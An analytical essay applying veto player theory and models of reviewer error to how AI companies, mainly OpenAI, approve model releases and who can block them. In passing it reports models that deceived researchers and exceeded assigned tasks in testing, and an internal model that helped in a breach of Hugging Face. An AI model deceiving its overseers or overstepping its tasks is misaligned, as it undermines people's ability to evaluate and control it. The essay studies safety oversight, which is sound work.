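# Veto points in AI companies' release decisions and whether they make safety gates effective

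## Veto player theory and how an AI company approves a release

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and then somebody decides whether to release it. A safety gate is a check that the model must pass before the company may train it further, let staff use it or release it. A gate can fail because the tests are poor or because nobody responsible for it has the power to block the model. Veto player theory, a branch of political science, studies who holds that power in an organisation and what follows when several people hold it. George Tsebelis built the theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare governments by how easily they can change policy, and extended it in a 2002 book.

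OpenAI faced a release decision of this kind in September 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal testing the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would hold the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026).

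The announcement gave a reason and named a spokesperson, but not the person who made the decision. Jain may have had the power to stop the launch. Jain may also have only advised a chief executive who agreed, or the chief executive may have decided before anyone had to object. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only when the chief executive wants to launch and the reviewer does not.

### From test results to a decision

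OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes each step of its approval process. It is a frontier safety framework, a company's published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The steps are fairly typical of the industry, and OpenAI notes that the two reports central to its process parallel those of its competitor Anthropic.

The first step is to decide whether OpenAI's framework applies. It covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if only staff will use them), and large changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of senior staff, settles doubtful cases.

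Capability tests come next. Staff run automated evaluations in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get from it. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report and judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. "High" means that the model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Critical" means that the model opens an unprecedented route to such harm. If there is too little evidence to judge, the SAG can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

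For a model over a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains with safeguards in place (the residual risk). The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. It is instructed to keep such requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

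The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person decides whether to launch and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote later to meet Californian and European law, still refers readers to the same appendix for details of who decides.

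### Which of these people are veto players

Tsebelis defines a veto player as an individual or collective body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The status quo is whatever happens if there is no agreement. In American lawmaking, it is the existing law, and the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to change it. In a release decision, the status quo is usually that the model stays unreleased.

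The related idea of a veto point comes from Ellen Immergut's work in the early 1990s on the stages of the political process at which interest groups could block health care reform. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) treats that work as the start of systematic comparison in this field. A veto point is a stage in a decision process at which a proposal can be stopped, and a veto player is somebody with the power to stop it. The difference matters inside a company because a process can have many stages but few people with that power. OpenAI's process includes a review by the SAG, but leadership may decide without the SAG's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", as a minority of American senators can to hold up a bill. The SAG is therefore an advisory body whose agreement the company does not need for a release. The board has a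 stronger power, to reverse a decision, but the company can launch without the board's prior consent.

After identifying the veto players, an analyst looks at the winset, the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Nothing changes if the winset is empty, while many different proposals could pass if it is large. Ganghof reduces the theory's general claims to three variables that determine the winset's size.

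The simplest factor is the number of veto players. Adding one can shrink the winset, the set of changes that would be approved over the status quo, or leave it the same, but can't enlarge it. Whether several reviewers also make fewer mistakes than one is a separate question, which depends on how often each errs and whether they make the same mistakes. Distance, which Tsebelis first called congruence, is how far apart the players' preferences are. Players whose preferences are further apart can agree on fewer changes.

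A committee that votes by simple majority and lacks cohesion, meaning that its members disagree among themselves, can often assemble a majority for some change, so it tends to be easier to get past than a united one. If a proposal needs a supermajority, disagreement has the opposite effect, because a dissenting faction can block it. Under unanimity, each member is a veto player. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) gives the European Union as an example. Its governments had long decided by unanimity, but an act introducing qualified majority voting took effect in 1987. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within about five years. A company's review group can leave the decision to even fewer people than majority voting does. At OpenAI, the chair of the SAG makes any final decision the group needs, so a group of many members may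 act as one person.

### Three players on a line of risk

Suppose a release decision is a choice of how much risk to accept, on a scale from 0 to 100. At 0, the status quo, the company does not release the model. At 100, it releases the model to everyone with no safeguards. Levels in between are releases with fewer users or stronger filters. Suppose also that three people or bodies hold real vetoes. A safety reviewer thinks the right level is 20, a board committee 30, and the chief executive 50.

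Tsebelis assumes that a player prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to their own ideal. A player with ideal level *p* therefore prefers a release at level *x* to no release (level 0) if |*x* − *p*| < |0 − *p*|, or 0 < *x* < 2*p*. The reviewer will accept any release below 40, the committee any below 60, and the chief executive any below 100. The winset is the set of levels that all three will accept.

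```
risk level   0         20        40        60        80        100
reviewer     |---------R---------|
committee    |--------------C--------------|
executive    |------------------------E------------------------|
winset       |===================|
```

Only releases below 40 can pass, because the most cautious veto player sets the limit. With a more cautious reviewer, whose ideal was 10, the limit would drop to 20. If a reviewer wanted no release on any terms, the winset would be empty and the model would stay where it was.

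If the reviewer moves from 20 to 40, through a change of mind or a new appointment, the reviewer's range extends to 80. The committee's range still ends at 60, so the winset runs from 0 to 60, just as it would without the reviewer, although the organisation chart still shows three vetoes. This is called absorption. A veto player adds no constraint if its preferences match another's or lie within the range of the others'. Only two of the three vetoes mattered in the first arrangement too, because the committee at 30 lay between the reviewer and the chief executive. One therefore learns little from counting the signatures on an approval form without knowing how much the signatories' preferences differ.

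The result depends on the assumption that people dislike too much risk exactly as much as too little. A real safety reviewer may mind excess risk far more than delay. A reviewer with an ideal of 40 who refused everything above 50 would lower the limit from 60 to 50, and so would not be redundant. Ganghof argues that Tsebelis's precise predictions come from strong assumptions about the shape of preferences, and that almost nothing general would follow without such assumptions.

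The winset is only the set of possible releases. Which one happens depends on who writes the proposal, a power that political scientists call agenda setting. If the chief executive makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the reviewer at 20, the chief executive's best choice is a release just below 40, which the reviewer finds barely better than no release. If the reviewer makes the offer, it is 20, and the other two accept. The vetoes are the same in both cases, but the company takes about twice the risk when the chief executive makes the offer. In practice the people who want a launch usually choose the model, the date and the terms, and reviewers respond.

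A veto that someone else can overrule is weaker still. A note in *Decision Making in Political Systems* explains that when the House and Senate can overrule a president, they can pass measures that both chambers prefer to the status quo, even if the president does not. On the line above, overruling the reviewer makes the levels between 40 and 60 possible.

A player can also lose a veto when others find a way to act without its approval. Tsebelis tells how the French president François Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing government. The government then put the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which did not need his signature.

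### Reviewers who answer to the person they check

The person who wants to launch a product can often dismiss the person who might object, whereas the president of the United States cannot dismiss the Senate. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the SAG and decides whether to reappoint members after their one-year terms. Leadership also decides what resources the safety work gets. Even if a company gave such a group a formal veto, the people holding it would still be company employees.

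Absorption can therefore result from one veto player choosing another. Tsebelis argues that in a parliamentary system, the parliament chooses the government, so the two start out with the same preferences, and parliament adds no separate constraint as long as the government has a majority. A chief executive who picks reviewers is in a similar position and can weaken the review without intending to, just by choosing people whose judgement they find sensible.

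The threat of removal can also change a reviewer's decision in advance. Suppose the chief executive could replace the reviewer whose ideal is 20 with one whose ideal is 40. If the first reviewer refuses a release, they lose their job and, after a delay, the limit rises to 60. A reviewer who foresees this may accept a release at 50 that they would otherwise block. How far the reviewer can hold out depends on how much trouble a dismissal would cause the chief executive through lost time, resignations by colleagues, bad publicity and perhaps a reaction from the board. If it would cause enough trouble, even an employee without tenure can have something close to a veto.

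Veto player theory also assumes that there are no side payments, meaning favours on some other matter in exchange for agreement. Companies violate this assumption more seriously than legislatures do, because a manager can offer a promotion or a bigger team next quarter without appearing to bribe anyone.

Veto player theory explains some but not all of the variation in power between prime ministers. Perfect data would probably not explain the rest, because most veto players in parliamentary democracies can themselves be removed. This is a reason to look more closely at power relations inside the government, and the same applies to companies. The consequences of a refusal matter even without any threat of dismissal. Tsebelis observes that a party in a coalition sometimes disagrees with a policy but does not want to bring down the government over it, and that in such cases the party is not a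 veto player.

### A persistent status quo may be a dangerous one

Veto player theory predicts that the status quo will last when there are many veto players whose preferences are far apart, but not that the status quo is good. Tsebelis points out that people should like policy stability only if they like the status quo, and was surprised "how often people ignore this tautology". Vetoes over a release produce caution only if disagreement leads to non-release and non-release is safe.

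A default against release can fail without drawing attention if it applies only to models judged to be over a risk threshold. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, so those who want to launch must show that they do. If the Safety Advisory Group finds that a model is below the threshold, the framework requires no further safeguards. The deciding judgment may therefore be the earlier, more technical one about test scores. This makes the company's handling of ambiguous scores important, and OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

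After a launch, the default changes from withholding the model to keeping it on the market. If the model from the example is already on sale at a risk level of 45 and new evidence prompts a review, the reviewer at 20 and the committee at 30 would accept only a lower level. The chief executive at 50 would accept only a higher one, up to 55. The winset is therefore empty, and the model stays at 45. Under the same rule that let the reviewer hold back a launch, the chief executive can now keep the product as it is. A company that wanted its vetoes to favour caution at this stage would need a different rule, such as one that let a single reviewer suspend a model until the others agreed to restore it.

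The alternative to a new model can also be an older one that people already use. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. On that measure, a veto would have left people with the worse-behaved system. The document also reports that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level for cyberattack and that its reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, so a reviewer could have had good grounds to refuse. But the reviewer would have been comparing the risks of two models, so the zero at the left end of the line was a simplification.

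The condition that withholding a model is safe fails most clearly when the model does harm while still inside the company. Staff run unreleased models for months, to test them and increasingly to do their own work. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI model never available to the public played a key role in the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since deactivated the model. A veto over release would not have stopped that model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that advanced models reached real organisations during evaluations.

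A company can also learn of a danger through its staff's use of a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a limited number of staff access to a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The internal trial was meant to find such failures, and it did, but it also exposed the company to them.

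One remedy is to put a gate earlier. By August 2026, OpenAI had written about the growing risks of developing and testing such models internally, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, it added an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, that could block the model before staff began to use it. The status quo at that gate is a model that nobody uses, which is much closer to the diagram's safe zero than a model that every engineer already uses.

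### Six questions for each case

A veto player explanation is easy to invent after the fact. If a launch went ahead, an analyst can conclude that the reviewer had no veto or agreed to it, and if the company stopped the launch, that somebody had a veto. Ganghof warns of this circularity. Analysts cannot observe preferences directly, so they infer them from the behaviour they want to explain, and if they have enough freedom to decide who counts as a player, they can make almost any outcome fit. Analysts can partly guard against this by asking the same questions about every case and answering them, as far as possible, from rules, dates and messages that existed before the outcome.

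1. Who could say no? This means a person or body without whose agreement the release could not go ahead, whatever their title. A seat in the meeting is not enough.

2. Who could overrule them? An override can be a formal decision by a higher authority to proceed despite a refusal. Replacing the reviewer, or sending the launch by a route that does not need the reviewer's consent, comes to the same thing.

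3. What did they know? Someone who has not seen the test results, or does not know that a launch is planned, cannot use a veto that exists on paper.

4. When were they asked? A reviewer who sees a model before anyone has fixed a date can still change the proposal. One who sees it in the last week can only accept it or cause a delay, and one who hears afterwards faces a status quo in which the model is already out.

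5. What would a refusal have cost? The costs may fall on the reviewer, as a lost job or lost influence, or on the company, as lost revenue or ground given up to a competitor.

6. What happened? The launch may have gone ahead, stopped, slipped by some weeks or changed in its terms. What became of the person who objected belongs in the answer too, since the next reviewer will have noticed.

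## When several vetoes reduce the chance of an unsafe release

The three people on the line of risk disagreed about how much risk to accept, but each knew how risky the model was. Even if real reviewers all want to release safe models and hold back unsafe ones, each will sometimes pass a dangerous model or stop a harmless one by mistake. The way the company combines their verdicts partly determines how many of these mistakes lead to a wrong decision.

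*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of combining reviewers' verdicts. In a hierarchy, a project must pass one reviewer and then another. In a polyarchy, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can accept it alone. Suppose each reviewer accepts a given project with probability *p*, independently of the other. The hierarchy then accepts it with probability *p*², and the polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the chance that the reviewers disagree. The polyarchy accepts projects with mixed reviews and the hierarchy rejects them, so the choice between the two depends on whether such projects are worth having on average.

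A hierarchy in this sense requires only that everyone agree before a project goes ahead, so it can exist without a boss. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a group accepts the same projects if it instead lets each one go ahead unless somebody vetoes it. The second rule relies more on communication, though, because reviewers have to tell the others what they have rejected. If a company treats silence as approval, an objection has no effect unless it reaches the person launching the model.

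### Three independent reviewers

Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each passes 30% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. If any reviewer can veto a release, together they pass 2.7% (0.3³) of unsafe models and 72.9% (0.9³) of safe ones. Other decision rules give very different results with the same three reviewers.

| Rule for release | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
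|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 90% |
| All three must approve | 2.7% | 72.9% |
| Two of the three must approve | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| Any one of the three can approve | 65.7% | 99.9% |

Majority voting beats a single reviewer on both counts. This fits the belief, which Sah and Stiglitz (1988) describe in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, that collective decisions avoid some of the worst errors. But majority voting releases eight times as many unsafe models as three vetoes do.

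Adding vetoes also blocks more safe models. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models under review are safe. A single reviewer releases 30 of the unsafe models and blocks 90 of the safe ones. Three reviewers, each with a veto, release about 3 unsafe models and block about 244 safe ones. The two extra vetoes prevent 27 unsafe releases and block 154 more safe models, which is worthwhile only if an unsafe release does more than about 5.6 times as much harm as a safe release does good. Most of the benefit comes from the second reviewer. The third prevents only about 6 more unsafe releases and blocks another 73 safe models, so adding a third is worthwhile only if the harm is at least nearly 12 times the benefit.

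This test may be easy to pass for many AI models. The harms that companies' frameworks are meant to prevent are far larger than the profit from one launch, and blocking a safe model often only delays its release. But three vetoes could be excessive for an ordinary product update, where the worst likely outcome is a week of embarrassment.

### Reviewers who read the same report

The 2.7% figure assumes that the vetoes are independent, which is hard to achieve inside one company. At OpenAI, for example, the people who judge a model work largely from the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, every reader of those reports is likely to miss it too.

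Suppose that in 80% of cases the report settles the matter, so that all three reviewers give the same verdict, right or wrong, and in the other 20% they judge independently. The share of unsafe models that pass is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2.7% = 24.5%.

That is nearly as bad as having one reviewer. Hiring more people to read the same report barely helps. With a hundred reviewers, 24% of unsafe models would still pass, because the hundred would act as one 80% of the time. Most of the extra blocking of safe models also disappears, since the three reviewers now pass 86.6% of them. The company would see little delay from its three sign-offs and might conclude that the process was working smoothly.

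The effect resembles absorption between players with the same preferences, but the remedy is for reviewers to look at different evidence. They can then catch each other's mistakes even if their values are identical. One could run separate tests, another could interview the staff who used the model, and an outside group could attack the model without first reading the company's report. Very different values give a committee little protection against a bad test that all its members trust.

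### An executive who overrides refusals

In the earlier example, three independent reviewers together pass 2.7% of unsafe models. If a chief executive overrides half of all refusals, regardless of whether the model is safe, half of the remaining 97.3% are released too, for a total of 51.4%. With a single reviewer whose refusals were final, only 30% would be released. Three reviewers do worse than that once the chief executive overrides more than about 28% of their refusals of unsafe models.

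Overrides do less damage when the chief executive can tell good objections from bad ones. If the chief executive overrode 80% of the refusals of safe models but only 10% of the refusals of unsafe ones, the company would release 94.6% of safe models and 12.4% of unsafe ones. Both figures are better than with one reviewer. An override can therefore correct the main defect of multiple vetoes, their tendency to block safe models, as long as the person using it has good information about the refusal and isn't acting only on a stronger desire to launch. A chief executive who hears of the dispute on launch day is unlikely to have that information, and one under pressure to ship is badly placed to set aside the desire to launch.

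### Approving because the others approved

Reviewers who know about the other vetoes may also vote differently because of them. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that this can lead a jury that must be unanimous to convict innocent people. *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) explains the logic. One vote to acquit prevents a conviction, so a juror's vote changes the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. In that case, the others have probably seen signs of guilt, and together these may outweigh one juror's doubts. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict, against their own evidence.

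The same reasoning applies to a release. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 models are unsafe. A reviewer whose own check raises an alarm should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 44%, but that drops to about 8% if the other two reviewers have approved it based on their own checks. Suppose all three reviewers think an unsafe release is five times as bad as a safe release is good, so they want to block any model with more than a one-in-six chance of being unsafe. Each reviewer would then block the model if they considered only their own alarm, but approve it if they assumed that the other two had approved.

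The reviewers can't all ignore their alarms, because then nobody's approval would carry any information. In equilibrium, where no reviewer can do better by changing strategy alone, each approves about 24% of the time when their alarm goes off. All three then approve 10.3% of unsafe models and 78.9% of safe ones, compared with 2.7% and 72.9% if they always heeded their alarms.

The reviewers aren't being negligent, because by their own values the company does better on average than if each had reported what they found. But those values may leave out harm to people outside the company, in which case the reviewers are acting rationally but toward the wrong goal. The effect also disappears if an unsafe release is more than about 12 times as bad as a safe one is good. An 8% chance that the release is unsafe is then too high, and a reviewer with an alarm should refuse whatever the others think.

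Bouton and colleagues tested voting rules of this kind in a laboratory. Participants each saw a private red or blue signal about a hidden state, voted without talking, and earned a reward if the group's decision matched the state. Under one rule, the group could change the status quo only if everyone consented. Under another, members could consent, dissent or veto, and a change needed a majority and no vetoes. When red and blue signals were equally informative, groups using the second rule made about a third as many mistakes as groups using the first, mostly because they rejected fewer good changes. When a signal against change was much stronger evidence than a signal for it, the two rules did about equally well, and both did far better than simple majority voting.

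A company could copy the better rule by letting reviewers record doubts without stopping the launch, and by requiring both a majority of positive votes and no refusals. It would need to choose the labels carefully, because renaming the options alone changed how groups decided in the experiment. The experiment also gave everyone the same goal, which a safety team and a product team may not share.

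The jury model assumes everyone votes at once, but sign-offs usually happen one after another. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a theoretical result that the same behaviour can arise when people vote in sequence. Its own experiments, which used larger juries than earlier work, found that people do vote strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Strategic voting alone therefore probably does less harm than the 10.3% figure implies.

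### Relying on the next check

A reviewer can also ease off because somebody else will look later, and Sah and Stiglitz found that this can be sensible. When they let reviewers choose their own standards, those in a hierarchy chose looser ones than those in a polyarchy. The first reviewer in a hierarchy knows that the second will recheck anything that passes, and the second knows that the first has already rejected some of the bad projects.

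Several reviewers can still reduce the chance of an unsafe release if each applies a looser standard than a single reviewer would. If each of three reviewers passed 50% of unsafe models and 97% of safe ones, together they would pass 12.5% of unsafe models and 91.3% of safe ones. Both figures are better than the original single reviewer's. The group would let through fewer unsafe models than that reviewer, who passes 30% of them, as long as each member passed no more than two in three unsafe models.

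In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites, as was proposed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less secure. The design researcher Don Norman summarises the reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Supposedly separate checks may share a weakness, people check less thoroughly when they know others are checking, and a safer system encourages its users to take more risks.

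Norman's example of the second problem is NASA's Genesis spacecraft. It crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. The case doesn't settle this, since a hundred careful people working from the same drawings could also have missed it.

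How much harm reliance does depends heavily on how fast it grows. Sagan's illustration started with a guard who was 75% effective and took 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each one added, so that six guards were useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, showed that the picture changes if each addition instead reduces effectiveness by a fixed proportion. Applied to reviewers who each catch 70% of unsafe models when working alone, the assumptions give these shares of unsafe models released:

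| Reviewers | No reliance | Each colleague cuts the catch rate by 5% | By 15% | By 15 percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 11.2% | 16.4% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 12.1% | 21.6% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.6% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 10.3% | 59.0% |

A second reviewer helps under every assumption. Under Sagan's assumption, four reviewers are worse than one. If each added colleague instead cuts a reviewer's catch rate by 15%, the fourth reviewer adds little. Bunn considers this proportional decline more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run them evidently don't believe that a handful of guards is useless. Bunn also notes that no public data existed on the strength of the effect.

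Adding people can also make each of them more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were so badly outgunned, and Bunn argues that they would be more likely to fight if they thought they could win. Similarly, a lone safety lead who expects to lose an argument has little reason to start it, but might do so if two colleagues also had vetoes.

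The third problem is that developers who trust the gate may take more risks and submit models they would once have fixed first. With three independent vetoes this hardly matters, because the gate would still reduce unsafe releases even if developers submitted many more unsafe models. It matters a good deal if the reviewers share a report, because they then let through 24.5% of unsafe models, only a little better than one reviewer's 30%. A rise in the unsafe share of submitted models from 10% to just over 12% would cancel that gain.

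### When a rival would release anyway

So far a refusal has meant that the harm does not happen. But a competitor may be about to release a similar model, and a company may then decide that its own restraint achieves little. Let *p* be the chance that a release causes serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, *r* the share of it that a rival would cause anyway, and *C* the cost to the company of delay. A company that weighs these against each other blocks the release if

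*p* × *H* × (1 − *r*) > *C*.

With *p* = 0.02, *H* = 100, *C* = 1 and no rival, the expected harm is 2, which exceeds the cost of delay, so the company blocks the model. At *r* = 0.6, the company's own contribution to the harm is 0.8, which is less than the cost of delay, so it releases the model. The decision changes at *r* = 0.5, although the model is just as dangerous. Companies face this question in practice, and OpenAI's framework has a clause on rivals' releases.

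An *r* of 0.6 could mean a 75% chance that a rival releases something that would do 80% as much harm. *r* rises with the number of rivals. If each has an independent 25% chance of releasing an equally harmful model, two rivals give an *r* of 0.44 and three give 0.58, so adding the third changes the decision.

Suppose two companies are both in this position. If the other holds back, *r* is 0 and each prefers to hold back. If the other releases, *r* is 0.6 and each prefers to release. In either case, neither company would do better by switching alone, but the outcome is worse when both release. The first model then causes an expected harm of 2 and the second adds 0.8, for a total of 2.8, whereas the two companies together would have lost only 2 by holding back. Each would accept the delay if it could be confident that the other would too. Without that confidence, reviewers at both companies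 will still approve release, even if the internal vetoes work perfectly.

This calculation has two weak points. The people estimating *r* often want to launch, and a rival's intentions are easy to exaggerate. The formula also assumes that the company counts everyone's losses. If it counted only the fifth of the harm that it would bear itself, the expected harm in its calculation would fall from 2 to 0.4, and the company would release even without a rival.

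*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an earlier stage of the competition, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. It calculates how much precaution each team would take in equilibrium. More teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, so can information about how the teams are doing. This last finding complicates a simple remedy for the two-company problem, because companies would need to know that their rivals are holding back, but knowing how close those rivals are to a launch could make them hurry.

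### One company's veto does not bind another

Misjudgment, as well as competition for profit, can lead companies to release dangerous models. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who care only about the common good, each of whom can take some step that affects all the others. If each acts on its own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) likens this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner valued the item more than anyone else did and so may have paid too much. With AI models, the first company to release is likely to be one that has underestimated the danger.

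In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the industry is a polyarchy, because any one company can release a model, even if each company is a hierarchy. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has three independent reviewers with veto power who each pass 30% of unsafe models, and so together pass 2.7%. The chance that at least one company releases is 1 − 0.973⁵, or 12.8%. With only one reviewer per company, it would be 83%. The same arithmetic applies to one company that submits the same model five times and gets independent verdicts each time.

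*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people invoke the curse mainly to stop others from doing things. The calculation gives this objection some support, because a polyarchy also lets through good projects that some companies wrongly block. If the five companies have similar safe models, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is released, even though each company blocks 27% of safe models. Strict vetoes at every company therefore harm the public less than they seem to, since another company will probably release a similar safe model. The company that wrongly blocked its own model bears most of the loss, which gives it a reason to loosen its review even when the public would prefer that it didn't.

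Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that would discourage agents from acting alone. A company following it would give some weight to its competitors' decisions not to release similar models. It could do so only if those competitors disclosed their decisions, and a company that shelves a model usually has commercial reasons to say nothing.

### Quantities that nobody seems to have measured

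All the rates in these examples are assumptions. AI companies do not appear to have published how often their reviewers pass unsafe models or stop safe ones, how often reviewers make the same mistake, how much reviewers rely on later checks, or how often management overrides a refusal.

Overrides would be the easiest to count if companies recorded every refusal and what followed. Companies could estimate the overlap between reviewers by having each write down a verdict before hearing the others, though agreement alone wouldn't show whether the verdicts were right. Bunn describes tests at American nuclear sites in which mock attackers try to break in and guards defend the site with harmless weapons. A company could similarly test its reviewers' verdicts by slipping a report with a known flaw into the review process and seeing who objected. The guards know when a test is under way and take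 more care than usual, so to learn much about reliance, the company would have to keep reviewers from knowing about the planted report.

Blocked safe models are harder to count, because a company rarely learns whether an unreleased model would have been harmless. The chance of serious harm is hard to estimate even from models that are released. If each release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, a company has about an 82% chance of getting through ten releases without one, so a clean record of that length is very weak evidence that the risk is low. Estimating *r* requires knowing what a rival would have released, and with what effect, if the company had decided differently.

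## Who can block a release under the companies' written rules

The reviewers in the examples above could each stop a model by refusing, but whether a real reviewer can do so depends first on the company's written rules. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published.

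### What the advisory group controls

Some passages of OpenAI's framework give the SAG more than an advisory role. The SAG approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. It also settles doubtful cases about which models the framework covers, so it has some control over which launches get a review.

The appendix also lets leadership decide without the SAG and sets no conditions for doing so, which removes much of this power. Urgent risks have a separate fast track, in which the SAG processes a report quickly, so the clause is not an emergency procedure. As written, it would allow leadership to leave the SAG out of an ordinary launch to meet a deadline.

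The rule against deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards doesn't give the SAG a veto, because the group's view of the safeguards isn't final. Leadership can "approve or reject" its recommendations, so the chief executive can decide that the safeguards are sufficient even if the group disagrees. The rule mainly prevents the chief executive from launching a High model while admitting that its safeguards are inadequate.

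Overriding the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would have some downside for OpenAI's leadership, because staff could find out. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. The public might not find out, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments but does not specifically promise to reveal that the SAG objected.

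The chief executive has considerable control over the rules themselves. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which follows the same process as a recommendation about a launch. If a threshold blocks a release, leadership can change the threshold unless the board intervenes. OpenAI had earlier planned a stricter process. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described a future framework with success criteria for launches, which the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would approve. The rules on updating the *Preparedness Framework*, published seven months later, give the committee no such role.

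### Four descriptions of the committee's power

The SSC is the OpenAI body most likely to hold a real veto, but OpenAI and its regulators have described the committee's power differently. The most important descriptions date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation. California and Delaware supervise charities, so their attorneys general could have objected to the change. Both obtained commitments from OpenAI before agreeing not to object.

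OpenAI's commitments to California are in its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Its commitments to Delaware are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

| Source | Who holds the power | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 | The SSC, "along with the full board" | Oversee launches and delay a release until safety concerns are addressed |
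| OpenAI, April 2025 | The SSC can review; the board can act | The SSC can require reports; the board can reverse a decision or impose a different one |
| California Attorney General, October 2025 | The SSC | Require mitigations, up to halting a release, even if the risk thresholds would allow it; also an "effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions |
| Delaware Department of Justice, October 2025 | The SSC | Require mitigations, up to halting a release, even if the risk thresholds would allow it |

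In the 2024 wording, "along with the full board" could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release, or that they can do so only together. The 2025 framework suggests the second reading, since it gives the committee access to information and gives the board the power to reverse decisions.

The two agreements, however, both give the power to halt a release to the committee by name, and neither makes a halt depend on a vote of the full board. According to the California memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority. The memorandum traces the committee's authorities to a written consent that the nonprofit's board signed on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI's public statement. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the committee, also said the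 agreements largely confirmed existing authorities. Most likely, the committee could already halt a release alone and the framework described its power incompletely.

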